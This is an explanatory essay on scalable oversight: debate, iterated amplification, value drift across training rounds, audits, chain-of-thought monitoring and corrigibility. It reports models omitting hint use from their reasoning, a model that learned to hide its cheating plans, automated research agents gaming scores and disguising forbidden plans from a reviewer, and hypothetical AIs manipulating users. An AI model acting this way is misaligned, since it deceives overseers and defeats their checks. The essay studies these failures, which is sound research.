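In the difficult cases, C searches for a program that predicts past data well, then applies it to new data. The program's record is a good reason to believe what it implies, even if nobody understands how it works. If the program makes short deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", HCH can follow the deductions, see that the rules explain the data, and adopt them by Bayes' rule. A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder for HCH to learn from. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation may contain a lot of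 information about them, but HCH would have to search for hypotheses that connect atoms to people.

If A is universal and C devises a plan to trick it, the engineers should not expect the trick to work. It might still work, since the definition concerns what the engineers believe. Someone who knew things that the group didn't would also have no reason to defer to it. Christiano accepts that the definition depends on a point of view but hopes for a better definition that doesn't.

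He also doubts that an unrestricted HCH would qualify, because complicated inputs can make a person behave badly. Restricting the inputs reduces that risk but also rules out conclusions that people can reach only from large inputs. He thinks systems that engineers could build would need additional mechanisms to be universal.

### False arguments with no findable flaw

A group might have every fact it needs and still be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates, many of them about physics, with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the error.

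Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be composite but have not factored. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, picks a number X, and argues that there are none below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor RSA-2048. The opponent can offer a proof that a standard test recognises composite numbers, but the dishonest debater can respond in the same way, insisting that the proof must have an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this trick, but they could not find a way to expose the versions they built for physics questions.

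Their method is to pick a substantial sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong, argue that it supports the answer, and repeat. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent sub-claims of this kind are all true is 1 in 1,024. The argument then almost certainly contains an error, but the debater who wrote it does not know where.

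Random checking doesn't help much when an argument is long. If one of an argument's 10,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding it. If it took 100 wrong steps to make the argument fail, the same check would catch at least one about 63% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't matter. They expect many important decisions to lack such an argument.

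This affects amplification as much as debate, since the person at the top of a tree also relies on steps that other nodes have checked one at a time. Earlier proofs suggested that debate could handle exponentially long arguments, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach a conclusion by a short computation, while the version a person could judge is too long for the AI to write out.

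### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes who has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

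In the RSA example, Bob would give neither claim a high probability, because he knows that at least one is false. To win, Alice would have to show which of his probabilities is wrong and in which direction, which would require knowing something about the factors. If neither player can find a flaw, Bob wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for questions where the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone can check in limited time with access to human judgement. First, an honest Alice can beat any dishonest Bob if she can split her claim into solvable sub-claims in a stable way. Second, an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, even if she obfuscates, using not much more computation than she does.

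Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. Suppose Alice's claim requires all of 1,000 independent sub-claims to be true, and they are. If Bob gives each sub-claim a 99.5% probability, the main claim's probability is below 1%, even though each of his estimates is close. If the claim is instead that at least 900 of 1,000 software tests pass, the same estimates make it almost certain.

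The protocol rejects a true claim when every available way of splitting it is unstable, because it can't distinguish such claims from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. A model can therefore know something and be unable to convince its overseers of it, which is the problem universality was meant to solve.

The proof that Bob can keep up requires Alice to settle on a strategy first, because it builds Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. Stability was also hard to define. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it used the probability of each sub-claim given the others. The July 2026 revision uses each sub-claim's probability on its own.

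Beth Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the result, said she was really impressed by the technical work. But she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up. The first reported attempt to train language models end to end in prover-estimator debate, using multiple-choice questions about long texts, failed. The experimenters argued that small models were not the only reason, and blamed a mismatch between what the theorems assume and how gradient training behaves.

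### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Meanwhile, AI companies can now turn slow reasoning into fast reasoning without human involvement. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes out a long attempt at a problem, a program checks the final answer but not necessarily the reasoning, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The answer key determines which attempts succeed, as the rules of Go determine who wins.

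Wei Dai has asked why companies rely on RLVR instead of iterated amplification. It seemed to him that language models, even after training on almost everything people have written, don't reason well enough for amplification to raise their abilities without limit. He wondered whether the problem was with the models, with reasoning itself, or with human reasoning, in which case HCH was never going to work.

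One commenter blamed fixable faults in the models and the shortage of evidence that limits any sealed tree. They also noted that much of the gain from RLVR comes from taking a long time to work something out and then training the model to do it faster, so part of Christiano's idea has succeeded under another name. A second commenter thought this works only if the model already has a sense of which approaches are promising. Mathematics and programming offer plenty of checkable examples for building that sense, and the second commenter expected this training to take models somewhat beyond the human range but not indefinitely further.

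Christiano proposed amplification for questions that have no answer key. Companies have little reason to start with these harder questions if they can improve their models quickly on questions with an answer key, so their choice to start with the easier ones is only weak evidence that amplification would fail.

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

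1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In another example with invented figures, a model is tested on 100 problems. Before RLVR, it has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 90 problems and no chance of solving the other 10. After RLVR, it has a 90% chance per attempt on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 4.5 problems on average and the trained model solves 54. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solves practically all of its 90, while the trained model still solves no more than 60.

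In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found this kind of crossover in tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with many. The researchers concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, while distillation from a stronger teacher can teach it new ways of reasoning. The second finding is encouraging for iterated amplification if the amplified group is in fact a stronger teacher.

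Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA disputed the general conclusion later that year. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. Xumeng Wen and colleagues questioned the measure, because a model with enough attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept their advantage even when the models were given many attempts.

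Both sides may be right about the training runs they studied, but the distinction matters less for questions without an answer key. A model that finds the right answer once in 256 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt was right, so making it reliable lets people do more with it.

### Whether written reasoning shows what the model did

Models trained this way write long chains of thought, which look much like the explicit reasoning amplification is supposed to provide. People can rely on a chain of thought as a record of the model's reasoning only if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

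Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, which showed that it had used the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the answer came from the hint.

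Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that one model often wrote openly about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to leave them out and continued to cheat. Pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning unreliable as evidence of its plans. An amplified group applies the same kind of pressure when it rates a model's explanations.

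Hints are a severe test because a model can use one without writing anything down, whereas it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that monitors that read the chain of thought caught misbehaviour much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. They also found that longer chains were generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use had not reduced monitorability much. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the company's new flagship model, reported that monitorability had decreased.

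One structural advantage of amplification is that people can read everything that passes between nodes in the tree. A node receives information from other nodes only through their messages and shared memory, whereas a network writing a chain of thought can also carry information in its internal activity without writing it down. People may not understand what they read, though, because copies of one model might use ordinary words in ways that only the copies pick up. The advantage also disappears after distillation, which replaces the tree with a single network and leaves no messages to read.

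## How errors in values build up over rounds, and what can correct them

Each distilled model helps to train its successor, so an error in one model's values can carry over into later rounds. Suppose a city uses iterated amplification to build an assistant that plans bridge repairs, and the version from round 5 gives slightly too much weight to keeping traffic moving. Its plans still look sensible, so nobody notices, and copies of it then help people judge the plans in round 6. How far the values drift depends on how much error each round adds and how much it removes.

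### Where errors enter the loop

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* accepts that imitation can lose many small details of what people care about, a loss that may be tolerable after one round but not after a hundred.

Amplification can also make rare failures more common. Suppose a model makes a disastrous decision once in a billion decisions, each amplified decision uses ten copies, and one bad copy is enough to spoil the result. The failure rate then grows about tenfold per round. After nine rounds, each decision depends on a billion decisions by the original model, and the chance that at least one of them was disastrous is about 63%.

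Even a perfect copy may not know enough to act well. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent driving a virtuous person to an important meeting when a pigeon is in the road. Running over the pigeon might be acceptable in a city with far too many of them, but not if it is the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every node the full context would defeat the purpose of splitting up the work. Armstrong thinks that for any complicated task, writing out every trade-off in advance would be as hard as building a fully friendly AI.

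Working without context is fine for multiplying 51 by 5,019, but much less so for a sub-task with side effects.

A node may also keep pursuing a sub-goal that no longer serves the original goal. In the FAQ's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views, and another group does this by counting every view three times. The reported views triple while revenue stays the same, even though neither group had bad aims. Anthropic has reported that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

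Selection can corrupt a model too. Armstrong describes a person who asks several copies of a model, each with a different random seed, for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan the person likes. Distillation then favours whatever produces likeable plans fastest. If this continues for a few more rounds, he expects the models to become extremely good at manipulating the person. By then, the person would have only the corrupted models to help fix the problem.

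An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1% of plans flatter the person and the rest are honest. The person accepts half of the honest plans and three-quarters of the flattering ones, and the next model learns to produce both kinds in the accepted proportions. The ratio of flattering to honest plans therefore rises by half each round. Flattering plans are about 7% of the total after five rounds and 57% after twelve, even though distillation has copied the accepted plans perfectly.

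Checking for corruption creates a similar pressure, because a person who rejects plans that look corrupt selects for plans that look clean. Some of those plans will be clean, but Armstrong points out that a corrupted model might be able to appear "more saintly than the saints" more easily than an honest one.

People in the loop may also cause drift on purpose. Someone who is happy with the models in their own round may not trust whoever has the same job ten rounds later. They could ask their copies for wording that would push those later people towards the right decisions, and test it on themselves first. Distillation would then produce a model that is good at manipulation. Armstrong stresses that this person need not be selfish and may sincerely believe that a manipulative but cautious model is better than more drift.

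In later rounds, the person also depends on copies to summarise information and predict the results of each option. If all the copies lean the same way, their summaries can push the person in that direction, even if no copy lies or conspires with another.

### Preserving alignment when the tasks change

Supporters of iterated amplification often say that each round must preserve alignment. Armstrong thinks this isn't well defined, because an agent is normally aligned only in certain circumstances and up to a certain level of power. For example, a spam filter serves its users well as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. If it gained that power, users could predict little about its behavior from its past record.

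He writes T[n] for the tasks that the model A[n] attempts and P[n] for the set of policies it can choose from. "Preserving alignment" could then mean:

If A[n] is aligned, its successor A[n+1] is also aligned, as long as A[n+1] has the same tasks T[n] and the same policies P[n] to choose from.

Armstrong agrees that some process could probably achieve this. But the new model will do more than the old one and have more options, so what its users need is:

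A[n+1] is aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1].

Suppose the assistant from round 5 only schedules bridge inspections, while the one from round 6 can also close roads. Engineers could show that the two schedule inspections equally well, but they would learn almost nothing from this about how the new one will use its power to close roads.

This is a good objection to any argument that compares each model only with the previous one on the old tasks, but it doesn't show that the new model will behave badly. A person takes part in every round and can judge the new tasks with help from the current model, so alignment on those tasks doesn't have to be inherited. But it then depends on the judgement of the amplified group, and Armstrong thinks the group's own members could manipulate it. Christiano answers that each round should pass on corrigibility instead of a complete set of values, because he hopes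 a corrigible model will help correct its own errors.

Armstrong also worries that the process has no clear destination. If the person values friendship but never defines it in enough detail, later rounds will fill in the definition somehow, and friendship might become an empty ritual. He describes the method as a random walk through possible minds in which imperfect local criteria determine each step.

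He allows that running the loop for a few rounds might be useful. A person with the help of A[10] might be better than he is at working out what humans value, and people could then use the answer to build a safe AI. He would count that as a success for Christiano, but it is a more modest plan than running the loop indefinitely.

A commenter who had spent a few months working with Ought agreed that putting humans in the system doesn't guarantee alignment. But they liked that the tree divides work into tasks people can understand, because researchers could isolate the moral questions and test the answers to those especially thoroughly. They admitted that distillation makes this messier.

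### A simple model of drift

The following model is only an illustration. Let e[n] be the share of decisions on which the model after n rounds departs from what its users would have endorsed at the start. Each round adds new errors, d, and removes a fraction c of the old ones:

e[n+1] = (1 − c)e[n] + d

If the first model has no errors and c isn't zero, this gives

e[n] = (d/c) × (1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)

Suppose each round introduces new errors in a share d of decisions and removes a fraction c of the old errors. Let d be 0.2%, or one decision in 500. If c is zero, the errors add up and reach 20% after 100 rounds. If c is a tenth, the total levels off at d/c, or 2%. If c is negative, each round makes the old errors worse, as when models learn from whatever pleased the last person.

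| Old error removed per round (c) | After 10 rounds | After 40 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| None | 2.0% | 8.0% | 20% |
| −10% | 3.2% | 89% | Every decision |

After ten rounds, the three cases differ by less than two percentage points, so an experiment of that length might easily fail to distinguish a process that will stay safe from one that will go completely wrong.

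In the model, the errors all point the same way. If their directions are random, they partly cancel, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. An error of 0.2% per round would then come to about 2% after 100 rounds. On this measure, random errors are less of a threat than a steady pressure to please the person, which pushes the same way every round.

Christiano and Armstrong disagree mainly about whether c is positive and stays positive. If the model learns mostly from fresh training on approval, as predicted in the FAQ, errors inherited through imitation have a good chance of disappearing. But copies of the previous model do much of the oversight, so an error they share may survive this training.

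A positive c in the early rounds, when people can still check much of the work themselves, would also not be enough. If c fell from 10% to 2% as the tasks got harder, and d doubled to 0.4%, the error would level off at 20% instead of 2%. Armstrong's objection applies to e[n] itself, since a single error rate means little if the decisions change from round to round.

### Audits by a stronger overseer

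The main way to keep c positive is supposed to be an overseer stronger than the model it trains. Suppose the old model's ability is 10 on some scale, the amplified group's is 30 and the new model's is 20. The group should then be able to recognise any harmful plan the new model can come up with.

Checking the model's reasoning thoroughly for every action takes too many resources, so the amplified group audits a random sample and gives a very large penalty for anything subversive. The FAQ compares this to tax evasion, which people would avoid even with a 99% chance of getting away with it if the punishment were terrible enough.

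Let p be the chance of an audit, q the chance that an audit detects a subversive action, G the reward for getting away with it and L the penalty for being caught. Subversion has a negative expected reward if

pqL > (1 − pq)G

If the group audits 1% of actions and catches 90% of the subversive ones it audits, the penalty has to be more than about 110 times the reward. If it catches only 50%, the penalty has to be about 200 times the reward, and if it catches none, no penalty is large enough.

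A larger penalty can therefore make up for rare audits but not for a blind spot. The repair assistant gives too much weight to traffic, and it might explain this openly in an audit. Copies of the previous version might find the explanation reasonable because they have the same bias. The person has to notice the problem, perhaps by reviewing a few whole plans without the copies' summaries.

A missed failure also matters more here than in an ordinary audit. Suppose each round has a 0.1% chance of producing a subversive model that passes all its checks. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance of at least one such model is about 9.5%. Copies of that model would then help audit the next one, so later audits might not catch the mistake either.

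### Reliability amplification

Reliability amplification combines several copies so that the group fails less often than any one of them. The simplest form is a majority vote. If each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p and the copies err independently, the chance that at least two out of three are right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For copies that are right 80% of the time, this is 89.6%. A vote of five raises it to 94.2%.

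Voting can't fix errors that all the copies share. Suppose each copy is right 80% of the time, all of them get the same 10% of questions wrong, and their other errors are independent. A majority vote is then right 86.9% of the time with three copies and 89.0% with five, and adding more copies can't raise it above 90%. In the bridge example, every copy gives too much weight to traffic, so they all vote for the same wrong answer.

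Votes are also hard to count when a question has many acceptable answers, and questions about what to do usually have many. Christiano's 2016 scheme therefore has three copies discuss the problem and each propose an action. Each copy then says which proposals it approves of, and the system chooses at random among those with the most approval. This helps only if good copies can recognise good proposals better than chance. If the copies can't tell one bad plan from 99 good ones, they can't get the failure rate below 1%.

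Long plans are harder still, because choosing one copy's first move may commit the group to a plan that only that copy understands. If that copy later fails, the others can't continue. The copies need a shared plan that any of them could continue. They must also be roughly equal in ability, because a much more capable hostile copy could persuade the others to approve a bad proposal.

Training on approval already gives some protection against random failures. If an overseer rates actions from 0 to 1 and fails 1% of the time, the average rating changes by at most 0.01, so an action that people strongly dislike will still score badly.

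All this discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the task, so making the system more reliable also makes it less able. Suppose an ability step adds 10 points of ability and makes failures ten times as common, while a reliability step lowers ability by 6 points and makes failures a hundred times rarer. Two ability steps and one reliability step then add 14 points and leave the failure rate unchanged. If the reliability step lowered ability by 25 points instead, the same sequence would lose 5. Christiano thought it plausible but not certain that the gains would outweigh the losses.

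### Security amplification

A model that is reliable on average may still fail almost every time on certain inputs, and majority voting makes failure on those inputs more likely. If each copy fails 90% of the time on some input, a majority vote among three independent copies fails 97.2% of the time.

Security amplification is meant to make such inputs harder to find. Christiano measures security by how much work an attacker must do, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. If each round doubled that work, an attack would take 1,024 times as much after ten rounds.

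One of his examples is a model that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". The tree can split a message so that each node sees one word and passes on only a description of its meaning. No node then has to read the whole phrase. An attacker would have to create a situation where a node is likely to write the phrase itself, which should be harder, especially if nodes vary their wording at random.

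An argument that is more convincing than it should be is harder to defend against. Nodes can check each step separately, and other nodes can judge whether the steps support the conclusion. But some arguments might convince people at every level of checking, and no number of rounds would remove them. Christiano wasn't sure whether to call such an argument a vulnerability, since one that passes every check may simply be good.

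He later concluded that splitting up the input can't solve the problem on its own. The tree can run any program, so a hostile input might cause harm through the tree as a whole even if every node sees only harmless pieces. Security amplification also removes only weaknesses that come from the person, so those the network acquires in training need a separate solution.

### Repeated learning and built-in biases

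None of these arguments shows how large c is in practice. Researchers have begun to study related loops, in which language models learn repeatedly from other models' outputs.

Ren, Guo and colleagues presented a theory of such loops at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, in *Bias Amplification in LLM Evolution*. Each generation starts with the same prior P₀, which represents the model's built-in leanings. It learns from the previous generation's examples, adopts the most likely hypothesis h and writes examples for the next generation. It also performs a task that rules out some hypotheses, leaving a set H_eff. If language models learn from examples roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, the loop settles on

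h* = the h in H_eff with the highest P₀(h)

For example, suppose a model initially gives short replies 55% of the time and long ones otherwise, and both kinds succeed at the task. After enough rounds, it will give only short replies.

The researchers tested the theory on a puzzle about cause and effect with 243 possible hypotheses, and on a word game in which a model proposes phrases to fit an acronym. By default, the model tended to use short, common words, and different filters could steer this tendency. Training that changed the model's weights amplified the bias more.

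The people in iterated amplification could act as the filter by rejecting answers that fail their checks. The theory then predicts that the starting model's biases will dominate wherever people aren't checking. But the theory only partly fits iterated amplification, because it assumes people can influence the loop only by ruling things out. A person who splits questions and weighs replies also adds fresh judgement in every round.

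### A preference that survived ten generations

A bias can also pass between models through data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. In their main experiments, a model with some trait generated number sequences, and a second model trained on them picked up the trait. The trait passed on only if the two models shared a base model or already behaved similarly. Models in iterated amplification might well share a base, since each could start from a copy of the same network.

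Those experiments covered a single round of training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues extended this to ten rounds in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They trained a copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, using 90 examples, and then had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They filtered out replies containing letters and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They then had this copy continue more number sequences and repeated the process. They ran three such chains.

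To measure the preference, they asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned owls. The first models in the chains mentioned owls every time. The rate was 55.6% after one round of training on numbers and 21.1% after ten. The original model didn't mention owls in any of 300 answers.

Between the first and tenth rounds, the rate fell by an average of about 10% of its value per round. This happens to match the value of c in the illustration above, but the decline slowed in later rounds and may not continue at that pace. Each round started with a clean copy of the original model, and the numbers carried over only part of the preference, so the rate fell without an overseer causing it. The decline is encouraging if the original model has good values. It is less relevant to a process that keeps training the same network, where Vo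 and colleagues say a preference might grow.

Their results are more worrying for audits. When they removed the default system prompt, a short text that tells the model what it is, none of the tenth-round models mentioned owls. But their internal activity was still shifted towards that of the owl-loving models on every question. The researchers also subtracted the original model's activity from a tenth-round model's and added the difference to the original model. At the strongest setting without the system prompt, this made the original model mention owls in 18.9% of its answers. An auditor who tested only behaviour, and did so without the system prompt, would have concluded that the preference was gone.

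The researchers chose two of their three chains because an unusually large share of the replies passed the filter. They studied one harmless preference in one small model, so the rate of decline may be quite different for other preferences or models. They also describe related work by Roe and colleagues, who restarted from the original model in each round and tested seven traits. Most traits faded or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

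### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Companies train language models today in a way that roughly parallels the hope expressed in the FAQ, that approval will correct what imitation gets wrong. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then use preference optimisation, which makes the answers that raters prefer more likely.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured how each training stage changes the positions a model expresses. They used four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. At many points during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then judged whether the answers supported, opposed or were neutral towards the position at issue. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with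 92%.

Imitation changed the models quickly. One Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points when it learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. When the same model learned from Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks, its probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these shifts in values were a side effect.

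Preference optimisation with two popular datasets changed the models much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, but one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 27 points, which seems fairly large. They suggest the effects were usually small because the preferred and rejected answers differed more in style than in values.

To test this, they built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The effect now depended on the training method. On immigration, PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, still barely changed the model's stance. DPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers, strongly increased support when the preferred answers were supportive and the model already leaned that way. When the preferred answers opposed the model's leaning, DPO moved the model only part of the way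 towards them.

This is evidence against relying on approval to correct errors learned through imitation. If the repair assistant's overseers choose between two plans that both favour traffic, their ratings can't correct that bias, however carefully they choose. They would need to compare plans that give different weight to traffic, so they would already have to suspect the problem. But Bhatia and colleagues studied one pass through training, with no amplified overseer or audits, so their results don't show what the full method would do.

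### Automated repair

AI systems can already do some of the work of finding and fixing faults in other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), also released under the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents a small model with a known fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sharing their scores.

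According to Anthropic, the agents made progress on all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For every fault, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Improvements from optimising for only one test didn't carry over to others, which is the kind of failure Armstrong predicts when a process selects for a single imperfect criterion.

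Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. In the FAQ's plan, the overseer is stronger than the model it trains. Sonnet was weaker, but automated tests partly made up for this because they let it try many repairs without having to understand which would work.

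The experiment was one round of repair with many attempts. The model to be repaired stayed the same throughout, and the repaired version never became the researcher for a successor. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a single round can remove a good deal of measured error, but it does not show that c stays positive over several rounds.

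It also gives little information about errors that nobody measures. Suppose each round adds 0.2% of error that the tests can detect and 0.2% that they can't, and automated repair removes 65% of the detectable error left from earlier rounds. The detectable error levels off at about 0.3%, so the test scores would look excellent throughout, even though the undetectable error reaches 20% after 100 rounds.

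The AI agents doing the research may also add errors. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Others copied the format of a test into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. But the monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed cheating that the agents would have considered acceptable.

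In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. On tasks that are hard to supervise, human judgement may not catch the agents' mistakes. If the next model will also do alignment research, people need to know whether they can trust its research as well as its aims. A test over several rounds would have to let each repaired model repair its successor, with ordinary training in between, and use checks that none of those models had helped to design.

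## Corrigibility when the user's own values change

Checking whether a repaired model is better than the old one requires a standard. If the standard is a full account of human values, someone has to produce that account, and every round has to copy it without loss. Christiano wants the loop to preserve corrigibility, which is a smaller target. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if it helps its users find and correct mistakes in it, stay informed about what it does, make better decisions, and keep effective control of their resources. Others had often used the word for narrower behaviour, such as respecting an off switch.

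If the bridge-repair assistant's job is to copy the city's values, giving too much weight to traffic is a copying error that later versions will inherit. A corrigible assistant instead treats that weight as a guess about what the engineers want and helps them find out that it is wrong.

It matters why an AI accepts correction. Suppose the assistant has its own long-term plan for the city and cooperates only because the engineers currently want much the same thing. Christiano warns that even a slight difference in values would make the assistant and the engineers adversaries, because any correction would interfere with the plan. He prefers an "act-based agent", which acts on what its user wants in the short term. Users want their AI to switch off when they press the button, so it does, and nobody has to design a delicate balance of incentives.

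This conflicts with a well-known argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that almost all AI systems will protect their goals from modification. Christiano thinks act-based agents are generally an exception, because they also take into account users' preferences about whether an AI protects its goals.

### The basin of attraction

Christiano also claims that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible. An AI normally has reason to build successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists. A corrigible AI instead aims for successors that share the user's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it can still tell that the user would want it to understand them better. Many slightly wrong starting points therefore lead to the same place, which is why Christiano describes a basin of attraction. He compares the process to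 walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm, instead of along a balance beam.

In a later discussion, Christiano described how a correction might go. Suppose an AI is talking to him in order to make him value X. He asks what it is trying to achieve, and it replies that it wants him to believe X. He tells it that it has misunderstood, that he doesn't want it to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't currently endorse, and that it should be careful about this in future. The AI then changes its behaviour. It could lie, but related questions would probably expose an inconsistency unless it kept up an elaborate set of lies. Christiano thinks an AI that works that hard to deceive people is clearly different from one that behaves corrigibly.

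If he is right, small errors in values shrink in each round, and engineers can concentrate on failures large enough to push a model out of the basin. In the simple model of drift, this is the main reason to expect c, the fraction of old errors that each round removes, to be positive. But the argument has several premises:

- The user wants to stay in control and hear the truth, and says so.
- The AI can predict that the user would object to a manipulative plan. Christiano thinks it is much easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to devise the deception. Yudkowsky has suggested that this is a very human-centred idea of what is easy.
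- The AI answers questions about its aims honestly, or its lies are poor enough for further questions to expose them.
- The user recognises a bad aim when the AI describes it.
- A correction affects the AI's behaviour in other situations and carries over to its successors.
- No error in training is large enough to push the AI out of the basin.
- The user remains a good judge of what needs correcting.

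Christiano grants that an AI that learns corrigibility may fail to apply it to unusual inputs, so corrigibility can't protect against that kind of failure. In 2017, he gave about 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that will matter for analysing AI systems.

Max Harms, who proposes training an AI to be corrigible and nothing else, agrees that an almost corrigible AI should help people make it more corrigible. But he doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy its users' immediate preferences. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, his proposal has led to essentially no empirical work, and there are no benchmarks or training runs for it, so the case for the basin still rests mostly on argument.

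### What a translator cannot pass on

Wei Dai doubts that a tree of short tasks can learn corrigibility at all. His analogy is a translator, whose feel for two languages is stored in the brain's connections and works only on whole sentences in context. If twenty excellent translators each get one word of a sentence, none of them can use that feel.

He thinks people's notion of corrigibility may work in the same way. When he tries to be corrigible, he notices that he builds a picture of the user from everything he knows and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, the user's control. This draws on knowledge of people and on judgement that he can't fully observe in himself. If a tree splits up the work of dividing a task corrigibly, its nodes may lose access to that knowledge and judgement.

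Christiano had already accepted a loss of this kind for skills in general. Keeping inputs short for security leaves what he calls an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common queries. Wei Dai asks whether such an overseer would still be corrigible enough. Someone who knows a language poorly often doesn't notice that a sentence has two meanings, and the overseer might likewise take requests too literally without realising it. In his example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that this is against the user's morals.

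The tree could learn from books and recordings or by questioning people outside it. Wei Dai sees the same dilemma there, because long exchanges with an AI might corrupt the person teaching it, while short ones leave out much of what it needs to learn. If most of the knowledge comes from outside the tree, he also sees no clear advantage in using the tree rather than ordinary machine learning to acquire it.

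### A simple core that gains competence

In reply, Christiano separates what an AI is trying to do from how well it does it. He says an AI that robs a bank because it misjudged its user has made a mistake but isn't incorrigible. It would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He expects a competent AI to avoid the mistake, and he doesn't think the mistake would be nearly severe enough to push an AI out of the basin of corrigibility.

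On this view, the nodes can start without the whole human notion of corrigibility. Christiano hopes to find a simple core of reasoning that amplification can make more competent without making it undermine the user's control. It would get better at things like modelling the user, noticing ambiguity, and deciding when to stop and ask. He isn't optimistic about finding a core that is already good at these.

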